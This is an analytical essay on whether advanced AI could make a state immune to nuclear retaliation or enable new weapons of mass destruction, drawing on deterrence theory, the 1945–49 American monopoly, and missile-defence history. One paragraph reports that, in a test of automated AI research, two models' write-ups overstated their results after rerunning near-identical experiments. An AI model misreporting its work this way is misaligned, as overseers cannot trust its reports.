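# New weapons of mass destruction and immunity from nuclear retaliation as possible results of advanced AI

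## What nuclear deterrence rests on and what advanced AI might change

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. Since the 1950s it has limited what the major nuclear powers can do to one another, because none of them can attack another without putting its own cities at risk. This holds even when one state is much stronger. The United States has an economy about fifteen times the size of Russia's and much stronger conventional forces. Yet it loses its leverage on matters that Russia cares about enough to risk nuclear escalation, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told the podcast 80,000 Hours. He said that contests between nuclear states depend less on which side is stronger than on which side will take the greater risk.

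Advanced AI might upset this condition by making one state immune to nuclear strikes, meaning it could keep the damage from any retaliation low enough to accept. AI might also help governments or smaller groups build new weapons of mass destruction. The likelihood of either outcome depends partly on how nuclear forces work and partly on how quickly AI can speed up science and engineering.

### Why survivable weapons deter

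An arsenal deters only if enough of it would survive an enemy's first strike. Strategists use the term "secure second strike" for the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still inflict unacceptable damage in return. The total number of warheads is a poor guide to this ability. Suppose one state keeps 1,000 warheads at a few known airfields, and another keeps 100 on submarines at sea. A surprise attack could destroy the first state's entire arsenal, while the second state would lose only the submarines the attacker had found.

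Counterforce attacks target an enemy's weapons and command systems rather than its cities. A disarming strike, also called a splendid first strike, is a counterforce attack meant to destroy all or nearly all of a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival can use them. A state that could disarm its rivals without suffering serious retaliation would have nuclear primacy.

States protect their weapons by where they put them. Land-based missiles sit in silos or on trucks. A silo is a hardened underground launch tube, which an attacker can locate but has to hit very accurately. Trucks move around and hide under netting, under bridges and in tunnels. Submarines can stay submerged for months, in water that blocks radar almost completely. Bombers are easy targets on the ground, but they can take off on warning, and a government can call them back. The United States keeps silos, submarines and bombers,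 known as the triad. Russia and China also have mobile launchers, while Britain relies on submarines alone. A mixed force is harder to disarm because the attacker has to defeat every part of it at once, using very different methods.

A government that doubts its silos would survive can also launch on warning, which means firing its missiles once sensors indicate an incoming attack, so that the attacker's warheads hit empty silos. But an intercontinental missile takes only about half an hour to arrive, so leaders would have minutes to decide, and the alarm might be false. In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system Oko falsely indicated an American attack, and the officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* retells the episode and argues that the less a state trusts its second strike, the more likely it is to automate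 its nuclear forces in dangerous ways. If that is right, AI could make nuclear war more likely by making governments doubt that their forces would survive, even if a disarming strike would fail.

### Three routes to immunity

Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, describe three ways a state could prevent a rival's second strike. It could destroy the weapons before launch, which requires locating every silo, truck, bomber and submarine. It could block the order to fire by disabling nuclear command and control, meaning the warning sensors, communications and procedures leaders use to decide on and order a nuclear strike. Or it could intercept the missiles in flight.

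A state can combine a disarming strike with missile defence, and their effects multiply. A missile shield that would fail against a full attack would be much more likely to stop the few missiles that survived a disarming strike. Whether missile defence "works" therefore depends partly on how many missiles would reach it.

### How good the attack would have to be

*A Simple Model for Calculating Ballistic Missile Defense Effectiveness* (Wilkening, 1999), a standard model of missile defence, defines the goal as a certain probability that no warhead leaks through. The same approach can cover a whole attack. Suppose the rival has N weapons, and each has a probability p of surviving the strike, receiving its order to fire and getting past the shield. If the weapons' fates are independent, then on average N × p weapons arrive, and the chance that none arrives is (1 − p)ᴺ.

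Suppose a rival has 300 nuclear weapons and all its launch orders get through. If the attacker destroys 95% of the weapons and intercepts 80% of the rest, then on average 15 survive the strike and three reach their targets. Each weapon has a 1% chance of arriving, so the chance that none arrives is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The chance that six or more arrive is about 8%.

| Destroyed before launch | Intercepted | Chance that one weapon arrives | Average number arriving out of 300 | Chance that none arrives |
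|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80% | 1 in 100 | 3 | 5% |
| 98% | 90% | 1 in 500 | 0.6 | 55% |
| 99% | 96.5% | about 1 in 2,850 | 0.1 | 90% |

A leader who wanted a 90% chance of escaping untouched would therefore need to reduce each weapon's chance of getting through to about 1 in 2,850. If the strike and the shield were equally good, each would have to stop a little over 98% of the weapons it faced. The leader would still face a one in ten chance of losing at least one city. Immunity doesn't strictly require stopping every weapon, since some leader might tolerate one or two explosions for a large enough prize, but the table shows roughly how hard the task is.

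The number of warheads still matters. If the rival doubles its force to 600, which it can do without inventing anything, and the attacker's performance stays the same, the 90% in the last row falls to 81%.

The same calculation is discouraging for defence against small attacks too. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Shielded from Oversight appendix 8* (2016) applies it to the American system of ground-based interceptors. If the system has a 95% chance of stopping each of five missiles, there is a 23% chance that at least one gets through. The appendix adds that 95% would be very hard to achieve, and that it is unrealistic to assume failures are independent, because the same component might fail in every interceptor or the enemy's countermeasures might confuse the whole defence.

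Correlated failures change the answer a great deal, and they can help either side. If the 300 weapons all fail or all succeed together, and the average number arriving is still three, then none arrive in 99 attacks out of 100 and all 300 arrive in the other. The chance that no weapon arrives rises from 5% to 99%. A scientific breakthrough could have a similar effect. For example, a sensor that revealed one submarine would probably reveal the others, so the attacker wouldn't need hundreds of separate successes.

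An error can spread through the whole attack in the same way. In the first case above, a software fault that disabled the entire shield would let through all fifteen surviving weapons. A leader who insists on a 90% chance of escaping untouched can accept only a 10% risk of failure, and a one-in-ten chance of such a fault would account for practically all of that, however well the interceptors perform in tests. Submarines make the problem worse for the attacker. According to Winter-Levy, a single boat can carry up to 200 warheads, so missing one could leave a large part of the rival's arsenal intact.

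The retaliating side's weapons could also share faults. Darby, an analyst at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, warned that a shared form of ageing could disable many warheads at once, whereas the accepted limits on reliability assume that warheads fail independently. An attacker might benefit from such a defect but could hardly count on it. Nobody can rehearse a disarming strike under real conditions, either. Lalwani asks whether a president who heard that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with 100% certainty would simply believe it. Even if the table's figures for p favoured a strike, the president would still have to trust them.

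### Old and new weapons of mass destruction

New weapons raise a separate problem because their makers need not be nuclear powers. The United Nations has defined weapons of mass destruction since August 1948, when its Commission for Conventional Armaments was deciding which weapons fell outside its remit. According to *New Types and Systems of WMD* (Zaleski, 2011), the commission listed atomic explosive weapons, radioactive material weapons and lethal chemical and biological weapons. It also included "any weapons developed in the future which have characteristics comparable in destructive effect" to the atomic bomb or the other weapons listed.

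The last clause defines these weapons by their effect, whatever their mechanism. A swarm of armed drones, which no treaty mentions, would qualify if it could kill on a comparable scale. The threshold is vague, however, because the same list includes chemical weapons and hydrogen bombs, which differ enormously in how much they can destroy.

Diplomats have tried before to ban weapons that nobody had built. In 1975 the Soviet Union proposed a general prohibition on new types of weapons of mass destruction, and it later suggested candidates such as infrasound weapons that damage internal organs and genetic weapons that affect heredity. Western governments refused to give up unspecified future weapons and wanted separate agreements on particular weapons, with a definite scope and a way to check compliance. A compromise text of 1978 urged states to prevent new types from emerging and said that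 they could negotiate specific agreements once somebody had identified a weapon. Experts told the negotiators in 1981 that no new weapons had been reported. The disagreement was partly about Cold War tactics, but inspectors also can't verify a ban on something that nobody can describe, and the same problem will apply to weapons designed with AI.

Although a new weapon would not protect its owner from retaliation, it could give a deterrent to a state without nuclear arms, or restore one to a state whose missiles no longer get through defenses. A government facing a near-perfect missile shield would have reason to look for weapons that don't travel by missile.

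### How far AI speeds up research

By late 2026 AI systems were doing much of the everyday work of AI research. In September OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research "intern". Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) describes it as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI aims to have a fully fledged automated AI researcher by March 2028.

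OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports internal estimates of how often agents (AI systems that work through a task on their own) completed research tasks without help. Between March and October, the share rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves finished models to users, and people remained central to the work. These figures cover only AI research, which happens on computers, so they don't show how quickly AI could improve a sonar array or a rocket motor.

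In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) make the best-known argument that the effect will spread to technology in general. They think it likely that AI will bring a century of technical progress in a decade, beginning soon after AI's total research effort equals humanity's. They use a standard economic model in which doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by a factor of only about 1.7, and each advance makes the next one harder to find. To progress ten times faster, the world would need about 21.5 times as much research effort at the outset, then 40% more every year to offset the growing difficulty. After ten years, research effort would be roughly 600 times its original level.

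Human research effort grows by about 4% a year and will never supply this, but AI research effort might. When MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote, more efficient models and more computing power were together multiplying AI research effort by at least 25 each year. Even if that fell to a factor of five a year, the effort would grow about ten-million-fold in a decade.

More thinking alone may not be enough, because research also needs laboratories, materials and experiments that can't be rushed. MacAskill and Moorhouse raise their requirement from about 1,000 times to 10,000 times to allow for this, and still find that it would be met by a wide margin. But they concede in a note that the case "no longer seems clear" under a different model, in which progress comes to depend on experiments that researchers must run one after another.

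Part of their reply to the objection applies less well to nuclear weapons. They point out that overall progress is an average, so mathematics, software and simulation could deliver a century's worth even if some laboratory sciences stood still. But a state that wants immunity needs progress in particular technologies, such as undersea sensors and the mass production of interceptors, which involve a lot of slow physical testing, so a century of progress on average could still leave submarines about as hard to find as they are now.

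If progress in undersea sensing did speed up, navies would struggle to respond. In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI makes progress in the field ten times faster. By 2040, before the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines had first deployed, the science would be fifty years beyond what planners would have expected at the end of that submarine's service life. They offer this as an illustration and don't predict dates.

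*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test that also suggests AI can't yet carry research forward by itself. The research group Epoch AI gave two leading models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours each on specialised processors and asked them to invent a training method. It compared their results with a method from a recent human paper that neither model had seen. Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after the testers allowed for how much its method slowed training down. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models' write-ups overstated the results, because the models had rerun nearly identical experiments and benefited from random variation. Newer models that had probably memorised the human paper still fell short of its method's gain.

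A Princeton-led team reached a similar result by another method, described in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (AI as Normal Technology). Agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The researchers who wrote those papers rejected both attempts. The agents had proposed some impressive directions but dropped them early based on poor data, and they left more than half their budget for AI use unspent.

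These tests are small, covering one training method and two papers, and the Princeton team's reviewers knew they were judging a machine's work. Owen and Bye also stress that progress has been exceptionally fast and that recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier. Still, the two results fit OpenAI's own figures. Agents are good and getting better at tasks that somebody else has defined, but they are much weaker at deciding what to try and at recognising when it has failed.

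### Cheap engineering and superintelligence

Claims about AI and nuclear weapons rest on one of two premises, and the evidence for them differs. The first is that AI will automate design, programming, data analysis and eventually much of manufacturing at a fraction of today's cost, using physical principles that people already understand. The second is that AI will reach superintelligence, becoming far better than people at nearly all cognitive work, and might then find methods that nobody can now describe. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as skilled people, would provide the automated engineering and might lead to superintelligence. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts put a 50% chance on AI outperforming people at nearly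 all tasks by 2047, and note that many now expect AGI within a decade.

Winter-Levy makes much the same distinction about detecting submarines. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellite radar, which would extend what navies already do. Or it could come up with an entirely new method, which is hard to say anything about in advance.

The technologist Ramez Naam accepts that AI could make engineering cheap but doubts a sudden leap to superintelligence. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimates that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, though he still expects AI to progress faster than nearly any other technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse give roughly even odds that such a loop would accelerate, but they think a century's worth of technological progress in a decade doesn't depend on it.

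The two premises affect the survival of a nuclear force differently. Cheap engineering would probably reach the rival as well, perhaps after some delay, and the rival could use it to build decoys, quieter submarines and more missiles. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that a much larger industrial base could support much larger nuclear arsenals, which would raise N in the formula above. Superintelligence is more dangerous to the rival because nobody can prepare a countermeasure to an unknown method. Even so, the leading state would have to turn the method into enough working equipment before anyone noticed, and its leaders would have to risk losing their cities if it failed.

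Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* observes that much writing on AI policy assumes a big enough lead would be decisive. The term "decisive strategic advantage" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* defined it as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. Even a lead of years in AI does not give the leader such an advantage while a rival can still destroy its cities. The leader would first have to become immune from nuclear strikes, and analysts disagree sharply about whether any AI lead could make that possible.

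## The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. Between those tests, only the United States had this new weapon of mass destruction, and no rival could retaliate in kind. This monopoly is the closest historical precedent for the lead that some writers expect from AI. It brought the United States few concessions, partly because there were very few bombs.

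### Few bombs and few bombers

The size of the stockpile was so secret that hardly anyone in Congress knew it. *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (Federation of American Scientists, 2010) recounts that Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law that put civilians in charge of atomic weapons, asked in a 1949 speech whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred. The Department of Energy (1993) later released official figures. The *Table of US Nuclear Warheads* from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, gives higher year-end numbers.

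| Year | Bombs, Department of Energy | Combined yield in megatons, Department of Energy | Bombs, NRDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 235 |
| 1950 | 299 | 9.53 | 369 |
| 1951 | 438 | 35.25 | 640 |
| 1952 | 841 | 49.95 | 1,005 |

The whole arsenal of 1949 had less than a third of the explosive power of the largest hydrogen bomb the United States tested in 1954. The Air Force could not have used even that much at short notice. In April 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission told President Truman that the country had no assembled bombs. Each bomb weighed about five tons, and a team of 39 needed more than two days to assemble it.

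The United States also had limited means of delivering its atomic bombs. In 1948 the Air Force had only about thirty bombers modified to carry them, all in one group at Roswell, New Mexico. These B-29s could not fly from the United States to most Soviet targets and back, so in a war they would have depended on bases in Britain and elsewhere. General Curtis LeMay, the new head of Strategic Air Command, tested his crews in January 1949 with a mock night attack on Dayton, Ohio, and none of them completed the mission as briefed.

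The atomic air offensive was still the core of American strategy for a war with the Soviet Union, according to the historian David Holloway. One plan from late 1948 called for dropping 133 bombs on seventy Soviet cities, more bombs than the United States then had. A committee set up by the Joint Chiefs of Staff reported in May 1949 that an attack on that scale would not defeat the Soviet Union. The committee estimated that the bombing would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40% and kill up to 2.7 million people, about a tenth of Soviet losses in the Second World War. But the Soviet army could still advance into Western Europe and the Middle East, and the attack might make the population more willing to fight. Holloway notes that the Chiefs built this conclusion into their next emergency war plan, Offtackle.

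### What the United States got from its monopoly

In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations an American offer to give up the bomb on certain conditions. An international authority would control uranium and run all dangerous nuclear activities, and no state could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would dispose of its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted a ban on the weapons first and controls later. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could block it in the Security Council.

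Researchers still disagree about why the plan failed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look for lessons about AI in nuclear history. Among them, Zaidi and Dafoe blame early Cold War tensions, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics, while Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The Soviet Union had grounds for that suspicion, because only the United States would have had bombs while the controls were being put in place, and only Americans would have known from experience how to make them afterwards. Even a better-drafted plan might have failed, however, because Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, and may not have been willing to stop it on any terms.

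The monopoly did not stop the Soviet Union from tightening its control over Eastern Europe. Secretary of State James Byrnes went to a conference in London in September 1945 hoping the bomb would make the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, more flexible about the governments Moscow had installed in Romania and Bulgaria. Molotov joked about the bomb and conceded nothing. Over the next two and a half years, communist parties took full control of most of the region, ending with Czechoslovakia in February 1948.

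Stalin said publicly in 1946 that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves. He had reason to say this whether or not he believed it, because giving way would have invited more demands. He also had some idea of how weak the American arsenal was, because Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who spied for Moscow, passed on information about American production.

In June 1948 the Soviet Union cut the land and water routes to the western sectors of Berlin. Truman sent about sixty B-29s to Britain as a warning, though the Air Force had not modified these aircraft to carry atomic bombs. The United States and Britain supplied the city by air until Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949. The nuclear monopoly did not prevent the blockade. It may have helped deter Soviet forces from shooting down the transport planes, but the prospect of a conventional war with the United States also deterred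 them.

*Compelling with the Bomb* (Downes and Glaser 2024) classes the American threat over Berlin as deterrence, because it was meant to stop the Soviet Union from doing something. Compellence, which is usually harder, means using a threat to make an opponent do something it otherwise would not, such as withdraw from territory. The paper counts only ten compellent nuclear threats since 1945, of which three succeeded. The first of the ten was Truman's warning to Japan after Hiroshima, and the second was a Soviet threat to Britain and France in 1956. By this count, the United States never used a nuclear threat to compel the Soviet Union during the four years when the Soviet Union could not have retaliated with nuclear weapons.

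A monopoly might still produce concessions without a threat. Fanlo and Sukin (2023) argue that a state with a vastly inferior arsenal will give in before a crisis begins, unless giving in would also threaten its existence. Downes and Glaser doubt that this happens, because large concessions would be easy to see and they know of none. The Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons in these years, yet it tightened its control over its neighbours. Stalin may have considered that control essential to Soviet survival, in which case Fanlo and Sukin's exception would apply. But that exception covers the disputes in which a leading state would most want leverage.

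### The argument for preventive war

If the monopoly was bound to end, the United States could either fight or threaten the Soviet Union while it lasted, or face a nuclear-armed Soviet Union later. The philosopher Bertrand Russell was the best-known civilian to reason this way. He thought that only a world authority with sole control of atomic weapons could prevent a war that would destroy civilisation. He therefore wanted the West to press Moscow to join such an authority while only the West had the bomb, and to threaten war if necessary. He thought Moscow would probably give in, but in a private letter of 1948 he accepted that a war would be worth fighting even if Soviet troops overran Western Europe first. He later denied having held such views, then acknowledged them in a BBC interview in 1959.

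General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote soon after the war that if the United States were truly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. Gentile writes that the idea of preventive war became widespread in the military, but that its supporters were often cryptic about it because most Americans believed their country should never strike first.

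The most open calls for preventive war came in 1950, when the Soviet Union already had the bomb. In August, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said the United States should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace. Days later, a newspaper quoted General Orvil Anderson, head of the Air War College, as saying he could destroy the Soviet atomic bases in a week if ordered to. The administration disowned Matthews's remarks, and the Air Force suspended Anderson.

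Truman's advisers rejected preventive war in NSC-68, a strategy paper of April 1950. They wrote that a surprise attack on the Soviet Union would be repugnant to many Americans, and that it probably wouldn't make the Soviet government surrender or stop its army from occupying most of Europe and Asia. Truman told the public that preventive war was a weapon of dictators. President Eisenhower wondered privately in 1953 whether duty to future generations might require the United States to start a war at the best moment, but his administration formally rejected preventive war the next year.

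It is hard to tell how much the moral objection mattered, because military planners also thought the attack would fail. Neither president had to choose between his principles and an easy victory, so their restraint is weak evidence of what a government would do if it believed it could disarm a rival with little harm to itself.

The opportunity also ended sooner than Washington expected. In July 1949 the CIA estimated that the Soviets would most likely have their first bomb in mid-1953, but they tested one the following month. According to an essay from West Point's Modern War Institute, British and American weather aircraft collected radioactive particles from the test on paper filters. Some senior American officials still refused to believe that the monopoly was over until they had seen other intelligence.

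### How American superiority ended

The Soviet Union's first bomb did not give it a secure second strike. In 1955 it had perhaps 200 warheads, while the United States had 3,057 by NRDC's count. Soviet bombers could hit Western Europe but would have had great difficulty reaching the United States and returning. In the meantime, Eisenhower relied on the threat of massive nuclear retaliation to protect allies without paying for a larger army. The Cato Institute (2013) observes that this policy was cheap and sustainable, at least in theory, only while the Soviet arsenal remained small and vulnerable to an American strike.

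The United States lost its immunity from nuclear retaliation gradually. The Soviet Union tested its first thermonuclear weapon in 1953 and an intercontinental missile in 1957. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, White House staff studied a limited first strike on the few Soviet missiles and bombers that could reach America. They thought it had a fair chance of success but could not promise that it would destroy every weapon, and many more Soviet forces were aimed at Europe. Kennedy did not adopt the plan. Over the following years the Soviet Union put large numbers of missiles in silos and on submarines. The American stockpile peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (2013), but by then it could no longer protect American cities from retaliation.

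The Soviet Union thus took about fifteen years to go from its first nuclear test to a force that could reliably survive an attack. For much of that time, the United States had about ten or more times as many warheads, but its leaders still acted as though the damage from even a few surviving Soviet bombs would be unacceptable.

### Does nuclear superiority help a state get its way?

Two statistical studies of this question, published in the same 2013 issue of *International Organization*, reached opposite conclusions. In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013) argued that nuclear weapons are poor tools of compellence. A state can't use them to seize territory it wants intact, and carrying out the threat would provoke a huge international backlash. The state making the demand has also been living without what it wants, so its opponent has reason to doubt that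 it would accept that backlash to get it. In a dataset of more than 200 compellent threats, they found that nuclear states succeeded about 20% of the time and other states more than 30%.

Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, analyzed brinkmanship, in which each side raises the risk of war until one backs down. He argued that the state with more weapons can tolerate more risk because it expects to suffer less in a nuclear war. For example, suppose a state values winning a dispute at V, would lose C in a nuclear war, and gets zero from backing down. It should hold out as long as the chance of war stays below V / (V + C). If V is 10 and C is 90, it can accept up to a 10% risk. If having more weapons reduces C to 40, it can accept up to 20%.

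To test the theory, Kroenig took 20 crises between nuclear-armed states from an older dataset and split them into 26 pairs of opponents, which gave him 52 observations, one for each side. The superior side achieved its basic goals in 53% of cases (about 14) and the inferior side in 15% (about 4).

Each side then attacked the other's data on the blog Duck of Minerva. Kroenig (2013) called the results from the rival dataset "bizarre", because they seemed to imply that military weakness helps a state make successful threats. Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority, Part III*, answered that earlier research had also found that powerful states often fail at coercion, since weaker ones have a reputation to protect. They made several objections of their own:

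- Kroenig had counted each event twice, once as a victory and once as a defeat.
- He had compared Soviet weapons with British and French ones in the 1961 Berlin crisis, as if the American arsenal did not protect those allies. This turned a failure for the superior side into several successes, and the overall effect vanished when they took alliances into account.
- Some of his cases involved no coercion. In the Congo in 1964, the United States helped Belgian troops rescue hostages, made no demand of Moscow and received no concession.

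Kroenig (2013), in *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority for Crisis Bargaining, Part IV*, replied that counting each participant was standard practice, since both sides in a crisis can win or lose. He also rejected pooling the arsenals of allies, noting that the United States opposed Britain and France over Suez in 1956. His main result held when he excluded states with a nuclear protector. He doubted that anyone could cleanly separate compellence from deterrence, even in the Cuban missile crisis.

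Sechser and Fuhrmann also said that superiority worked no better than a coin flip, because the superior side won only 10 of the 20 crises. Kroenig was right to call this misleading, because in their own table eight crises had no winner and the inferior side won only two. If the 12 crises with a winner had been decided by coin flips, the superior side would have had only about a 2% chance of winning at least 10. But the United States was among the winners in seven of those ten crises, and India, which has much larger conventional forces than Pakistan, won two more. Twenty crises are too few to separate the effect of warheads from that of being stronger in general.

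Later work has mostly weakened Kroenig's case. Logan (2022), in *The Nuclear Balance Is What States Make of It*, objected that warhead counts leave out other military capabilities and what leaders believe about the balance. According to Air University's *Disentangling from Nuclear Superiority Brinkmanship Theory*, superiority had no significant effect on outcomes when Logan reran Kroenig's models. Fanlo and Sukin found that superiority was associated with victory between states with arsenals of similar size but gave no advantage when the gap was very large. Downes and Glaser criticize both original datasets because most of the cases contain no nuclear threat. In Sechser and Fuhrmann's data, only 6 of the 50 threats by nuclear states included one.

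We can learn little from this about a state that is truly immune to retaliation. In the formula above, such a state would have a C close to zero and could accept almost any risk of war. Kroenig's crises all involve two nuclear powers, and in most of them each could hurt the other badly. The United States was closer to immunity before 1949, since the Soviet Union could not bomb American cities with nuclear weapons. Even then C was far from zero, because the United States could have lost its allies in Western Europe in a war.

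### The atomic analogy for AI

Some features of the monopoly carry over well to AI. A state with a lead in AI would also expect rivals to catch up, partly by spying. Hatz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord, drawing on Soviet espionage against the bomb project, argued that key ideas about AI would leak even under wartime levels of security and that rival teams would stay close behind. A state in the lead that proposed to freeze the competition would probably meet the same suspicion that Baruch did. Boudreaux and colleagues note that the superpowers agreed to limit the spread of nuclear weapons only once each was vulnerable to the other.

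The parallel is less certain for production. The United States had few bombs because plutonium and enriched uranium took years to make, whereas a developer can copy a finished AI system onto any suitable computers it has. But a state would still have to build the sensors and interceptors that immunity requires, and, like the Air Force in 1948, it might have too few working copies of a revolutionary weapon.

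AI can speed up AI research, whereas having atomic bombs did not help a country build more of them. If this effect is strong, a lead of a few months could widen, and a rival could not count on catching up in four years the way the Soviet Union did. If it is weak, the 1940s are a better guide to how long a lead in AI might last.

The leader in advanced AI would face much more dangerous opponents than the United States did during its nuclear monopoly. In 1949 the Soviet Union could retaliate only with conventional forces, mainly by invading Western Europe, and American planners thought this ruled out an easy victory. Russia and China can retaliate with nuclear weapons, a far stronger deterrent than the conventional threat that held the United States back.

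Rivals might also not know when one of them had pulled ahead. The Modern War Institute's essay notes that nothing like the paper filters of 1949 will detect the first superintelligent system, and that any decisive lead in the contest between hiding and finding nuclear forces may be brief and hard to measure. Downes and Glaser argue that a nuclear advantage has the most coercive influence when it comes as a surprise, because the target did not allow for it when entering the dispute. One of their main examples is Japan in August 1945. The United States revealed its advantage by destroying a city and could do the same again, but a state that had secretly learned how to find submarines would have trouble proving it without showing the other side what to fix.

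## Missile shields from the Strategic Defense Initiative to Golden Dome

A missile shield is much harder to hide than a new way of finding submarines. Its radars, interceptors and satellites take years to build, mostly in view of the other side, which can use that time to prepare a response. In *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, the physicists Lamb and Grego (2026) estimate that the United States has spent more than $500 billion on missile defence over roughly seven decades. They write that no American system has yet been shown to be capable of stopping even one long-range missile under the conditions of a real nuclear attack.

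### Why the superpowers agreed to stay exposed

In 1967 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, tried to persuade the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that both countries should limit their missile defences. Kosygin found it strange to restrict weapons that protect people. McNamara replied that if the Soviet Union built a shield, the United States would add enough missiles to overwhelm it, and both countries would have spent heavily without becoming safer.

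Another argument was that a shield gives both sides a reason to strike first in a crisis. It works best after its owner has launched a disarming strike, and the rival, knowing this, has a reason to fire before it is disarmed.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 put this reasoning into law. It allowed each side two sites with 100 interceptors each and banned interceptors based in space, at sea, in the air or on vehicles. In 1974 the two governments cut the limit to one site each. The Soviet Union kept its site around Moscow. The United States opened one in North Dakota in 1975 to protect missile silos and closed it within months. The treaty slowed the build-up of offensive weapons less than its supporters had hoped, because both sides spent the 1970s putting several warheads on each missile.

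### Reagan's programme and the software problem

In March 1983 President Reagan asked American scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". His request led to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme that critics called Star Wars. Reagan offered to share the results with Moscow.

SDI's planners wanted to attack missiles at every stage of flight. In the boost phase, which lasts a few minutes, the missile is large, fragile and very bright, and still carries all its warheads. It then releases perhaps ten warheads, along with any decoys, which coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes. The final phase, after they re-enter the atmosphere, may last only 40 seconds. People could not direct thousands of shots in that time, so computers would have to track the targets and assign the weapons, a job called battle management. An early government study, the Fletcher Report,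 estimated that the software would need 6 to 10 million lines of code.

David Parnas, a software engineer who had worked on flight software for the US Navy, resigned from SDI's computing panel in June 1985 and set out his reasons in a series of short essays. The programmers would have to tell the computers how to recognise missiles and decoys that the enemy had designed to fool them. The computers would have to keep working together while the enemy destroyed some of them. The battle would be over in minutes, leaving no time to correct a fault. Most importantly, large programs become reliable only after people have used them and fixed the errors that turn up. In *Why We Would Never Trust the SDI Software*, Parnas (1986) concluded that the United States could never give up deterrence for a system that it could not verify was correct through actual use.

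The panel Parnas had left published its findings that December as the Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985). Its main conclusion was that the software was feasible, but it conceded much of Parnas's case. It accepted that the software would contain errors and that nobody could run a full-scale test short of war. It did not expect artificial intelligence, automatic programming or program verification to solve the problem by themselves.

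The panel's solution was to redesign the whole system around small groups of satellites that could fight mostly on their own. Contractors had instead designed the weapons first and expected battle management to take less than 5% of the budget. The panel had found that tight coordination, such as making sure that two satellites never shot at the same missile, improved performance by only about 20% and caused many of the difficulties. If the groups were nearly independent, engineers could test a few and infer how the rest would perform. The panel compared this with testing nuclear missiles, which nobody has fired all at once either. If one type hits its target in 16 out of 20 tests, planners can expect about the same rate in a war.

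The comparison is weaker than it looks, because all the battle groups would run nearly the same software. If that software misclassified a certain decoy as a warhead, every group would make the same error in the same battle.

Parnas and the panel also judged the shield against different goals. The panel thought that by 2000 to 2010 a shield could leave Soviet planners unable to count on a successful attack, though it did not expect early versions to be nearly perfect. Even an untested shield can do that, because a cautious attacker has to assume it might work. But a government that wants immunity from retaliation has to be confident that its own shield will work, so Parnas's objection fully applies.

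### What AI coding and machine-checked proof can settle

AI largely removes the objection that nobody could write so much software to a high enough standard. In a machine-checked proof, a computer verifies every step of an argument that a program meets its specification. In 2009 a team in Sydney completed such a proof for the core of an operating system, about 8,700 lines of code, after some 20 person-years of work. At that rate, 10 million lines would have taken about 23,000 person-years. AI systems can now write both the code and the proofs, and redo the proofs whenever the code changes, which matters because engineers would have to update a shield for decades. AI could also devise and simulate millions of attacks to find ones that defeat the system.

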